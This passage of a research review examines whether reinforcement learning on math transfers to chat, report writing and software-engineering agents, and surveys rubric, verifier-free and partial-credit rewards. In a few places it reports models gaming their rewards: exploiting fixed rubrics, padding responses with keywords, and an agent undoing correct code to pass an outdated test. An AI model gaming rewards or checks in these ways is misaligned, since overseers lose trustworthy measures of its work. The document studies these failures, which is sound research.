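Their base model already wrote usable programs, which probably explains the difference. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through the math problems, then reached 81.1% by the fifth. They attribute the early coding scores mostly to how fast each run learned the response format. Yin and colleagues' 8B base model wrote line breaks as literal characters, which stopped its programs from running. Repairing 239 responses raised its MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1% before any training.

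Yin and colleagues argue that the math gains reflect better reasoning. They sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to between 19.6% and 21.6%, while format errors were rare throughout. However, they counted runaway repetition and restatements of the problem as reasoning errors, so some of the drop may come from fewer of those failures rather than from better mathematics.

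Some of the coding gain may still be specific to math RL. On MBPP, the math-trained model beat the chat-trained one by 4.7 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.0 for Qwen3-8B and 5.0 for Llama. These leads are about as large as the LiveCodeBench gains from math RL in models that had already learned to answer properly. MBPP has 399 problems, so no single lead is conclusive, but the math-trained model was ahead in all three comparisons. On HumanEval, the math-trained models had no consistent lead.

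Zhang and colleagues again disagree, since their chat training lowered the math average from 53.5 to 51.6. They too used a language model to judge the chat responses, so a reward without reference answers doesn't guarantee a gain in math. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model learns to reward correctness and sound reasoning as part of what people prefer. If so, the benefit should depend on the particular reward model. They checked two smaller reward models trained on the same preference data, and both produced similar math gains, but they did not check a weak one.

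### Mixing the domains and ordering the stages

Training on a mix of math and chat can keep the math gain and most of the conversational one. When Yin and colleagues used half of each and scored everything with the reward model, the model reached 78.6% on MATH500, 54.0% on AlpacaEval and 76.6% on Arena-Hard. Using a verifier for the math half raised MATH500 to 81.0% but lowered AlpacaEval to 46.5%. The 2.4-point gain on MATH500 may be chance, since two training runs of the first mixture differed by 2.0 points on that test. Those runs differed by only 1.5 points on AlpacaEval, so the 7.5-point loss there is harder to dismiss.

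Jiang and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 math and 5,000 open-ended prompts. It matched the math score of the version trained on 10,000 math problems and came within half a point of the best open-ended score. Bhaskar and colleagues also report that an equal mixture improved both math and chat.

Training in stages gives less consistent results. When Yin and colleagues trained a 4B model with math RL and then on chat, it scored 83.2% on MATH500, the highest of their 4B models, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval. When chat came first, the math stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2% and barely changed the Arena-Hard score. The two-stage models had twice as much training as the others, and no model spent both stages on the same domain, so it isn't clear how much of the MATH500 gain came from the order and how much from the extra steps.

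Zhang and colleagues compared two orders of math and chat training after an initial stage of instruction-following training. With math last, Qwen3-4B averaged 62.3 in math and 42.1 in chat. With chat last, it averaged 60.3 in math and 44.9 in chat. The overall average was 48.3 either way, so the order mainly affected which skills did worse.

Their own method, CARE-RL, tries to reduce the interference. After each stage, it finds the main directions in which the weights changed. When a later stage proposes an update, the method splits it into parts that agree with those directions, parts that oppose them and parts unrelated to them:

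new update = unrelated part + 1.2 × agreeing part + 0.2 × opposing part

CARE-RL also uses a better judge for chat, which classifies each request as needing a checklist or an overall judgment before it scores any response. With both this judge and the update rule, the math-last order reached 62.9 in math and 46.9 in chat. Chat reached 45.0 with the judge alone, and 43.5 with the update rule and a simpler judge. A weakness in the chat reward therefore caused much of the apparent damage from the order of stages.

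The number of prompts also affects math and chat performance differently. After chat training on about 1,000 prompts, Yin and colleagues' model scored 76.4% on MATH500 and 34.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 29.9% on AlpacaEval after math RL on 5,000 problems. With 5,000 chat prompts, MATH500 rose by less than 3 more points, while AlpacaEval reached 61.2%. Larger sets also received more training steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. The results do suggest that the first steps of RL bring most of the math gain and that good conversation takes longer to learn.

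### Rewards that need no verifier

Jiang and colleagues trained the same base model with several rewards for open-ended prompts and compared them with math RL. With a rubric reward, for example, a language model judges which criteria on a checklist the response meets.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Base | Open-ended average |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 |
| Math RL | 22.6 |
| Word overlap with a reference response | 23.8 |
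| Model's own probability of the reference response | 27.5 |
| Rubric | 28.3 |
| Preference reward model | 28.8 |
| Ordered keywords and style checks | 31.1 |

Math RL did almost as well as word overlap, the crudest useful reward, but much worse than the other useful rewards. Random rewards scored low, so the gains in this experiment depended on what was rewarded. However, random rewards have helped in other experiments that bear on whether training only brings out existing ability.

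Jiang and colleagues' own reward performs best in the table. A language model picks out the key points of a reference response and a few keywords for each. The reward measures the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the reference and the new response, and short programs check features such as length and formatting. When the researchers counted keywords without regard to order, the average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, because the model being trained learned to write very long responses that contained more keywords.

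Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, removed the verifier from questions that do have reference answers. Their method, VeriFree, lets the model write its reasoning, inserts the reference answer and uses the probability that the model assigns to it as the reward:

R = π(y* | x, z)

Here x is the question, z the reasoning and y* the reference answer. If the reasoning concludes that there are seven apples and the reference answer is six, the model will usually give "six" a low probability, so the reasoning receives a low reward. When only one wording of the answer is correct, the expected reward is the same as with an exact-match verifier.

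Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to raise Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Training with a model verifier reached 65.9%. A version trained with VeriFree but without math questions still improved on math benchmarks. They also tested SimpleRL, a math-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. Math training had raised its MMLU-Pro score from 47.8% to 51.2%, while General-Reasoner-7B, which other researchers had trained on questions from many subjects, scored 58.7%. On the law questions, the base model scored 25.1%, compared with 30.5% after math training and 35.2% after the broader training. General-Reasoner used far more questions, so the comparison favors it. VeriFree does not extend to essays or reports in this form, because Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens.

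Rubrics can cover longer answers, but models learn to exploit them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction against a fixed rubric. The reward rose steadily, but the win rate against the starting model leveled off within a few hundred steps. They got better results by having a frozen copy of the model compare pairs of stories on one criterion at a time and adding a new criterion every 100 steps. Human readers preferred the resulting model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. They didn't compare against a math-trained model, but they observe that the gap between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks has widened as developers scale up RL on the checkable ones.

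Rubrics in medicine and science have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found smaller effects on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than with its own rubrics, and links this to the types of criteria in each. On HealthBench, 22.5% of the criteria reward the absence of something undesirable, compared with 8.6% in the paper's rubrics. A rubric that mostly rewards what a response includes does little to discourage bad advice.

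### Long-form analysis and research reports

Most of these experiments test conversation, so they are weak evidence about analysis. Yin and colleagues' models generated single responses without extended reasoning or tools, and a good reply to a chat request may need no evidence beyond what the model learned in training. ResearchQA is closer to research, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models scored higher on it when trained on math last than when trained on chat last (43.9 versus 40.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 46.0 versus 44.5 for Qwen3-4B). Training on chat last gave higher creative writing scores, by 11.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.3 points for Qwen3-4B.

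These results are weak evidence that math training improves scholarly answers and harms fiction. The standard deviations reported for the Qwen2.5-7B ResearchQA scores are about 2 points, so the smaller difference could easily be noise. Both orders also included chat and instruction-following training. For the model trained on math alone, Zhang and colleagues report only a combined chat average, which did not improve.

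*R2-Write* (2026) offers one reason why math habits might not carry over to writing. When leading models reason before writing, they mostly plan, and they rarely check their work or backtrack, which help greatly in math. A model may have learned to look for mistakes in a proof but not to treat a weak paragraph as a mistake. Training models to reflect and revise as they write, as the paper does, improved results on creative writing and research-report benchmarks. Bhaskar and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning helps once the reward covers the target task. Their Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 29.0 on three chat benchmarks when chat RL required it to reason before answering, and 23.5 when it answered directly.

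Developers of research agents have mostly responded by rewarding the reports themselves. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), an agent searches for sources and writes a report, which receives a combined reward:

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

Half of the reward therefore depends on the quality of the criteria written for that question. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats writing the criteria as a research task, since nobody can list what a good answer must contain without first learning the subject. Its agent looks up facts and common errors before it writes the criteria. Even a thorough rubric grades only the answer, so training a model to judge whether a question is worth asking requires other signals, such as the citation data in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026).

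Training on reports can transfer to tasks with short answers. *RubricEM* (2026) used only long-form questions in its RL stage, and the agent also improved on short search questions. The agent averaged 55.5 on four report benchmarks, the highest score among the open models compared. This experiment tests transfer from reports to checkable answers, while the question for math RL is whether training on checkable answers improves reports. To test that in the same setting, researchers could train one copy of such an agent on math and another on chat, with equally long training stages. Experts would then compare the two agents' reports without knowing which agent wrote them.

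## Training experiments with software engineering agents

Most transfer studies test coding only with competitive programming problems. No published experiment appears to have trained one copy of a model on math alone and others on something else, then compared them on repository tasks, so the evidence on real software work is indirect. Training agents on coding tasks or on office work raised their scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 issues in real repositories, by about 5 to 6 percentage points. The agents also seem to have become more careful about testing and finishing their work. Rewarding correct math answers could teach some of those habits, but probably not all.

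### The missing experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested their math-trained models on 18 benchmarks, none of which involves a repository. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not test their math-trained model on SWE-bench. The closest evidence comes from Nemotron-Cascade. Wang and colleagues measured changes in its SWE-bench Verified scores over the math stage, and these were small enough to be noise.

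DeepSeek's models allow a rougher comparison. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne et al., 2025) lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 49.2% for DeepSeek-R1, both with the Agentless procedure. But R1's training also included code, logic and human preferences, so we can't tell how much of the 7.2-point difference came from math.

Newer reports from model developers are even harder to interpret. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a first RL stage that mixes all the automatically checkable tasks except end-to-end software engineering, because mixing tasks helps prevent performance from dropping on individual ones. Software engineering has its own later stage because its attempts take much longer to generate and would delay training on the other tasks. The model is therefore never trained with RL on math alone before it trains on other tasks.

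Cost is probably one reason for the gap. An attempt at a repository task can take over a hundred steps, and the effect of math training may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro, researchers could need about 13 attempts per task from each model, trained and untrained. They would also need a starting model that already works well in its agent harness, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop through which it acts. Otherwise, math RL might raise the score just by teaching the model to end its turns properly. Researchers could then train separate copies of that model on math, contest problems or repository tasks, using the same amount of computing for each and ideally repeating each run several times.

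### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested transfer within software engineering. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model that uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token, for one pass through 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these, the agent has to make a specific change to a real repository. In the other 700, it has to produce a result in a command-line environment, such as a file or a working program. The agent sees the specification but not the tests for the requested behavior.

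For each attempt, the reward is

R = G × (requested checks passed / all requested checks)

where G is 1 if every test of existing behavior still passes and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks a single existing feature earns nothing, so the agent can't trade old behavior for new. Command-line tasks have no tests of existing behavior, so G is always 1.

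Partial credit lets the training algorithm rank failed attempts. This matters because the algorithm is related to GRPO, so under a pass-or-fail reward it would learn nothing from a group in which every attempt failed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | +4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | +12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
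| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | +14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | +10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | +7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | +20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

DeepSWE tasks require new features whose reference solutions add 668 lines on average. Terminal-Bench tasks are done on the command line. In SWE-Marathon, agents have up to ten hours to build a complete system, and the number of solved tasks rose from one to five.

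Three of the six intervals include zero. Mehta and colleagues pooled the five independent task sets (Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3) and found an average gain of 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0, so chance differences between the tests are unlikely to explain the gain. The intervals don't cover variation between training runs, because there was only one run.

Two of the baselines are published scores. For DeepSWE, Mehta and colleagues used the leaderboard's 31.0%, but the untrained model scored 26.5% in their own test, so the reported gain may be too low. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, they did not test the untrained model, and some of the gain could come from differences in how the two teams ran the benchmark. This weakens the evidence that the gains carry over to new harnesses, because only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon used harnesses absent from training,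 and the SWE-Marathon result depends on four tasks.

The researchers didn't train comparison models on math or on cheaper, automatically collected coding tasks, so the experiment can't show that expert-written tasks were necessary or that math would have helped less. All three authors work for Surge AI, which sells such tasks, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

*CodeMidas* (2026) reports similar gains from training on tasks derived from existing source code. Its model improved from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model's attempts grew longer during training, whereas Kimi's median attempt on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98. Agents can evidently improve without writing more, so longer output is a less likely explanation for the gains here than in some of the math experiments.

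### Four ways of almost finishing

In the researchers' own DeepSWE test, the untrained Kimi model failed 83 tasks, but usually not by much. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested behavior, and 84% of the failed attempts broke nothing that had worked before. Mehta and colleagues compared attempts before and after training on tasks that only the trained model solved. They describe four kinds of failure:

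- **Lost requirements.** One task listed 20 requirements, including two functions that had to belong to a particular object. The untrained model wrote both functions but put them in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137.
- **Narrow testing.** Another task asked for default parameter values in named and anonymous functions. The untrained model's code handled only anonymous functions, and so did all its tests. The trained model began with the named example in the specification and then tried several other forms.
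- **Silent regressions.** The model had to stop the pages of a website from shifting as they loaded, while keeping their visible elements. The untrained model deleted two components and judged the deletion harmless. The trained model first noted what had to stay.
- **Weak ground truth.** A task called for a two-dimensional equation solver but provided no reference results. The untrained model decided that the problem was really one-dimensional, then checked its solver against data based on the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out the input that should produce it and used the pair as a test.

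These examples come only from the trained model's new successes, so they don't show how common each failure was or how often the trained model still fails in the same way. Mehta and colleagues link each improvement to a feature of their tasks or reward. These links are plausible but untested, since they didn't train a version without partial credit or without the penalty for breaking existing behavior.

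### Which of these habits a math reward could teach

Math RL shares two of the four features that Mehta and colleagues consider important. The model can't see how the grader will check its answer, and it has no correct solution to compare with, so it has to find its own mistakes. The usual math reward lacks the other two, which are credit for each requirement met and a penalty for damaging something that already worked.

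Building an independent check seems the most likely habit to carry over. Substituting an answer back into an equation, or counting the same objects in two ways, is similar to what the trained Kimi model did with the equation solver. Attempts that include a good check should reach the right answer more often, so math RL should reinforce checking. An earlier result from *To Mix or To Merge* is evidence against this, because the math-trained model became worse at judging its own solutions.

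Math RL might also discourage narrow testing, but less reliably. A model that guesses a formula after trying three small cases still earns the full reward if the guess is right, so training favors broader tests only on problems where hasty guesses tend to fail. Hidden tests in competitive programming come closer to what the agent needs, because they run the program on many inputs.

Overlooking a condition in a math problem often changes the answer, so math RL gives some practice in keeping track of requirements. But a contest problem typically has a few conditions in one paragraph, while the agent had to remember 20 through a long series of edits. An all-or-nothing reward also gives a solution that misses one condition the same score as one that misses them all.

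I don't see how an ordinary math reward could teach a model to protect a program's existing behavior, since a math problem has no working system that a bad answer could break.

That may make little difference on DeepSWE, where most failed attempts left existing features intact, but it would matter more in a large system with many users.

One experiment measured how much checking a model learns when only the outcome earns a reward. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to write a repair and a test for it. A correct repair earned 3.0 points. The test could earn up to 1.5 more by catching faulty versions of the repair and agreeing with the official grader. On a fixed set of repairs, the model's tests rejected 87.4% of the incorrect ones, compared with 73.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone. RL that rewarded only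 correct repairs produced about a third of this improvement.

Rewarding outcomes therefore teaches some checking, but much less than rewarding the checks directly. The outcome-only version was still trained on repositories, whereas a model trained on math would have to transfer the habit of checking to a new kind of work. The one-third figure therefore probably overestimates what math RL could achieve.

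### From office work to repositories

Surge AI also ran an experiment with no software engineering tasks in the training set. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web searches and similar tools. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by the model Kimi K2.6, then used RL on the same tasks. Its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. It also improved by 3.5 to 9.6 points on three tool-use benchmarks.

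Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, examined how the same model's behavior changed on SWE-Bench Pro:

| Measure over 731 tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Attempts that edited files again after a test passed | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Information retrieved more than once | 22.5% | 14.3% |
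| Average lines added | 415.5 | 111.7 |

They suggest that long office tasks train an agent to set the right immediate goal, keep track of what it has learned, remember the larger goal and verify the result. In one office task, the untrained model recorded a rule that every course in a timetable had to be at second-year level, but later broke it while fixing an overloaded semester. In a software task, the untrained model wrote a correct parser, then undid the correct behavior to pass an outdated test. The trained model avoided both mistakes.

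The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is unlikely to be due to chance. Ritchie and colleagues found 77 tasks that only the trained model solved. Since the total rose by about 42, the untrained model alone must have solved about 35. A split of 77 to 35 is strong evidence of a difference between these two models, although another training run might give a different result. The researchers analyzed the 77 new successes but not the roughly 35 new failures, so their account leaves out whatever the training made worse.

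The transfer may come from imitation or terminal practice rather than from the structure of office work. The model learned partly by imitating Kimi K2.6 and could have picked up its habit of running tests. Mehta and colleagues did not evaluate the imitation and RL stages separately. Their training set also included work with terminals, which agents use constantly in repositories.

The reward is another possible explanation. Ritchie and colleagues describe it as the share of criteria an attempt satisfied, but Mehta and colleagues report that low-scoring attempts could earn up to 0.40 for effort. An attempt received 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, and small amounts for ending normally and using a variety of tools. This may have taught the model to keep working and submit something, but it wouldn't directly explain the smaller edits or more frequent tests.

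Office training added 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, while coding tasks in the Kimi experiment added 4.7. The difference doesn't show that office work is better preparation, because the Kimi model started about 40 points higher and had no imitation stage. The office result makes transfer from math to repository tasks more plausible, because it shows that training without repository tasks can help. However, a spreadsheet task that takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool use has much more in common with repairing a repository than a math problem does.

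### When agent training does harm

Training an agent in one environment can also make it worse in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text-based environments at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), household chores (ALFWorld) and a science laboratory (SciWorld). They ran each experiment three times, with two versions of the starting model. Scores outside the training environment fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. For example, after training on Sokoban, one version's success rate in WebShop dropped from 34.4% to 15.0%.

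Training in some environments damaged the agent's other abilities less than training in others. Liu and colleagues link this to how much information the agent has to read at each step and how far ahead it has to plan. Realism mattered less, as training on Sokoban preserved other abilities better than training on the more realistic household tasks. Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so they also added irrelevant text to the agent's training inputs. This raised average scores on other tasks by a relative 5.7% to 42.5%. But the scores were still below the starting model's in 14 of 15 comparisons, so the extra text mostly reduced forgetting and did not produce transfer.

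Liu and colleagues tested neither mathematics nor software, but if the same two factors matter for software engineering, a math problem would be a poor training environment. Its statement is short and doesn't change as the model works, while a repository contains thousands of irrelevant lines and changes with every edit.

Their results may differ from Surge AI's because the models had different training before RL. One of the starting models Liu and colleagues used had already had supervised fine-tuning on three of the environments. During RL, it lost less performance in those environments than the other starting model did, but more on Sokoban, which the fine-tuning had left out. A large recent model has probably been trained on a lot of software work before RL begins, which could protect its coding ability during training on office tasks or math. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had much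 less of this earlier training. The two groups also used different rewards and training methods, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### From software to mathematics

Researchers have also tested transfer in the opposite direction, from software to math. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on bug fixes from GitHub, using an issue description and the relevant files as the prompt. A response in the wrong format scored −1. Otherwise, the reward was the textual similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's change and the one the project's developers had accepted. Calculating this reward takes little compute because no code has to run, but a correct fix scores low if its text differs from the developers' version.

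The finished model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified when it generated 500 candidate repairs per issue and used tests to choose among them. In a simpler test, where it was given the correct files and made one repair per issue, it scored 34.8%. The starting model scored 5.4%, but only 12.2% of its repairs were in the right format. A version with supervised fine-tuning matched the RL model on format and scored 29.6%, so the 5.2-point difference between them is a better estimate of how much RL improved the model's skill at repairing code.

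| Benchmark (scores in %) | Start | SFT | RL on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, strict format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| CRUXEval, predicting inputs | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, predicting outputs | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Under strict grading, the model gained 10.5 points on MATH without any math training. When Wei and colleagues also accepted answers in another common format, the gain shrank to 2.8 points, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent transfer came from where the model wrote its answer. Lenient grading also turned the SFT model's 9.2-point loss into a small gain. The larger improvements were on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a short program will do, but SFT produced almost the same gain on output prediction.

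*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports that training on ALFWorld's household chores alone can also help with math and science. Qwen3-8B trained with an RL objective for critical reasoning scored 87.7% on MATH-500 and 53.4% on GPQA-Diamond, the highest averages among the models compared. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate expert actions in the same environment lowered its GPQA-Diamond score by 6.9 points. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ALFWorld was among the worst environments for preserving other agent skills, so the training method may matter as much as the tasks.

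## Theories of why gains transfer or vanish

Math RL could help with other tasks by teaching the model a new way of reasoning or by making it use an existing one more often. In the second case, it helps only where the model already has a suitable method but uses it too rarely. It can also hurt performance, because training the model to favor one method can make it less likely to use another that a different task needs.

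Most of the evidence on ordinary math RL fits the second account. But RL has taught a small model to solve programming puzzles that it had failed in thousands of attempts. This training required partial credit for incomplete solutions, which the usual math reward doesn't give.

### More reliable or more capable

The best-known evidence for the second account comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after RLVR, with up to hundreds of attempts per problem. In both mathematics and competitive programming, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers'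 own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to AIME 2024 problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid argument for five of six problems (they left out one ambiguous case), and the trained model had one for four of six. Most of the base model's rare successes therefore seem genuine, though the sample is tiny.

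They also found that the base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the base model could have written them itself. This fits the small shifts in word choice that Huan and colleagues measured after RL. But the test used only two problems, and it averaged over all the tokens in a solution, so a solution could score well even if it contained one crucial step that the base model would almost never take.

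By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model no matter how many attempts both were given.

Later work shows that the totals hide changes in both directions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a 1-in-256 success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time.

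Longer training may make gains more likely to transfer. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite an experiment called ProRL, in which prolonged RL let a model solve more problems. The gains came on puzzles made of letters on a grid, where the base model did poorly.

Ordinary GRPO has trouble learning from such problems because it gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this with solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that their model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on the stronger model's solutions, and then ran GRPO on a larger set of problems. Average pass@256 on three math benchmarks rose 9.8 points above the base models' score, while ordinary RLVR lowered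 it by 0.5 points. The new solution methods probably came from the stronger model, so this is weaker evidence that RL alone can find them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but the gain from better formatting was much larger.

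### Gains from random rewards

If RL mainly brings out existing habits, an uninformative reward might sometimes work too. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, 24.1 with rewards for incorrect answers and 13.8 with rewards for format alone, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers.

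*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from training on random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limits are 1.2 and 0.8 times the old probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08, but it can fall to the lower one, 0.72, so clipping restricts only decreases. Random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally often, so on balance it rises.

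For this Qwen model, one likely habit was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the paper's authors, reports that the share of answers with such code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy rose with it.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes two rival explanations. The first is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second explanation is that strong models from any model family can improve under random rewards, and that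 the clipping effect is too small to matter.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the random-reward gain but finds that the test setup probably underestimated the base model's accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether a math instruction came with the tokens, which suggests that the prompt alone can elicit useful behavior, which random updates then reinforce.

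Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. So the result doesn't show that correct rewards are unnecessary, but it means that a higher score after math RL, especially on an older benchmark, is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the math. The finding that chat training nearly matched math RL on math and code also supports this conclusion.

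### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues developed a theory in which RL creates no new strategies but can still produce transfer, forgetting and wider coverage. A language model facing problem x first picks a strategy z, such as searching every case, and then carries it out to reach an answer y:

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

On each training problem, RL favors the strategies that can lead to a correct answer. These preferences carry over to a new problem to the extent that the model represents the two problems similarly, which the theory measures as the overlap between their features. Let S be the set of strategies with the most total support from the training problems, weighted by this overlap. Let M be the set of strategies that are valid for the new task, and p₀ the base model's probabilities. Cheng and colleagues prove that training eventually leads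 to

p(valid strategy after RL) = p₀(S and M) / p₀(S)

The trained model drops every strategy outside S and keeps the base model's relative preferences among those that remain.

Suppose the base model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and training keeps only A and B. Dividing their probabilities by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, while C falls to 0. If the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly, its success rate changes as follows.

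| Strategies valid for the new task | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C only | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The same training can therefore double success on one task and eliminate it on another. The shifts are smaller earlier in training or with less overlap. Each strategy's probability on the new task is multiplied by the factor by which its probability changed on a training problem, raised to the power of the overlap, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. For example, suppose training on one problem raises the probability of strategy A from 0.2 to 0.3 and B from 0.3 to 0.45, and lowers C from 0.5 to 0.25. If the new task starts with the same probabilities and the overlap is 0.5, A rises there from 0.2 to only about 0.25.

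The theory could also explain why SFT causes more forgetting. RL supports every strategy that works on the training problems, but SFT supports only those in the demonstrations. If the teacher always used A, the model would lose B as well as C.

### How far the assumptions limit the theory

The theory assumes that all tasks share a fixed library of strategies and that the base model already gives each one some probability, so it can't represent a model learning a new strategy. It shows that reweighting existing strategies is enough to produce transfer and forgetting, but real models may also change in other ways.

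In the theory, the model chooses a strategy by a linear softmax, which scores each strategy by a weighted sum of fixed features and converts the scores to probabilities. The features of different training problems must be orthogonal in the theory, so that learning from one problem doesn't affect another. Cheng and colleagues say that linear independence is enough, but 48,000 math problems would still need at least 48,000 feature dimensions. In a real model, similar problems share features, and the features change during training.

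To predict success rates, the theory also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task. This excludes an obvious way that math training could improve coding, which is by teaching the model to work more carefully.

The formula also depends on a small penalty for drifting from the base model. Without the penalty, the model converges on whichever valid strategy it was most likely to use at the start. In the example, the model would use only B, and its success rate on a task that needs A would fall to 0 instead of rising to 0.4. Huan and colleagues trained without such a penalty. Even with the penalty, S includes both A and B only if their support is exactly equal. If A worked on 1,001 equally relevant training problems and B on 1,000, S would include only A.

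Real training stops well before that limit, so the formula is more useful for understanding the direction of a change than its size. Even the direction is hard to predict, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure S or the overlaps in a real model. They interpreted why some benchmarks rose and others fell only after seeing the results.

### Counting strategies and solved problems

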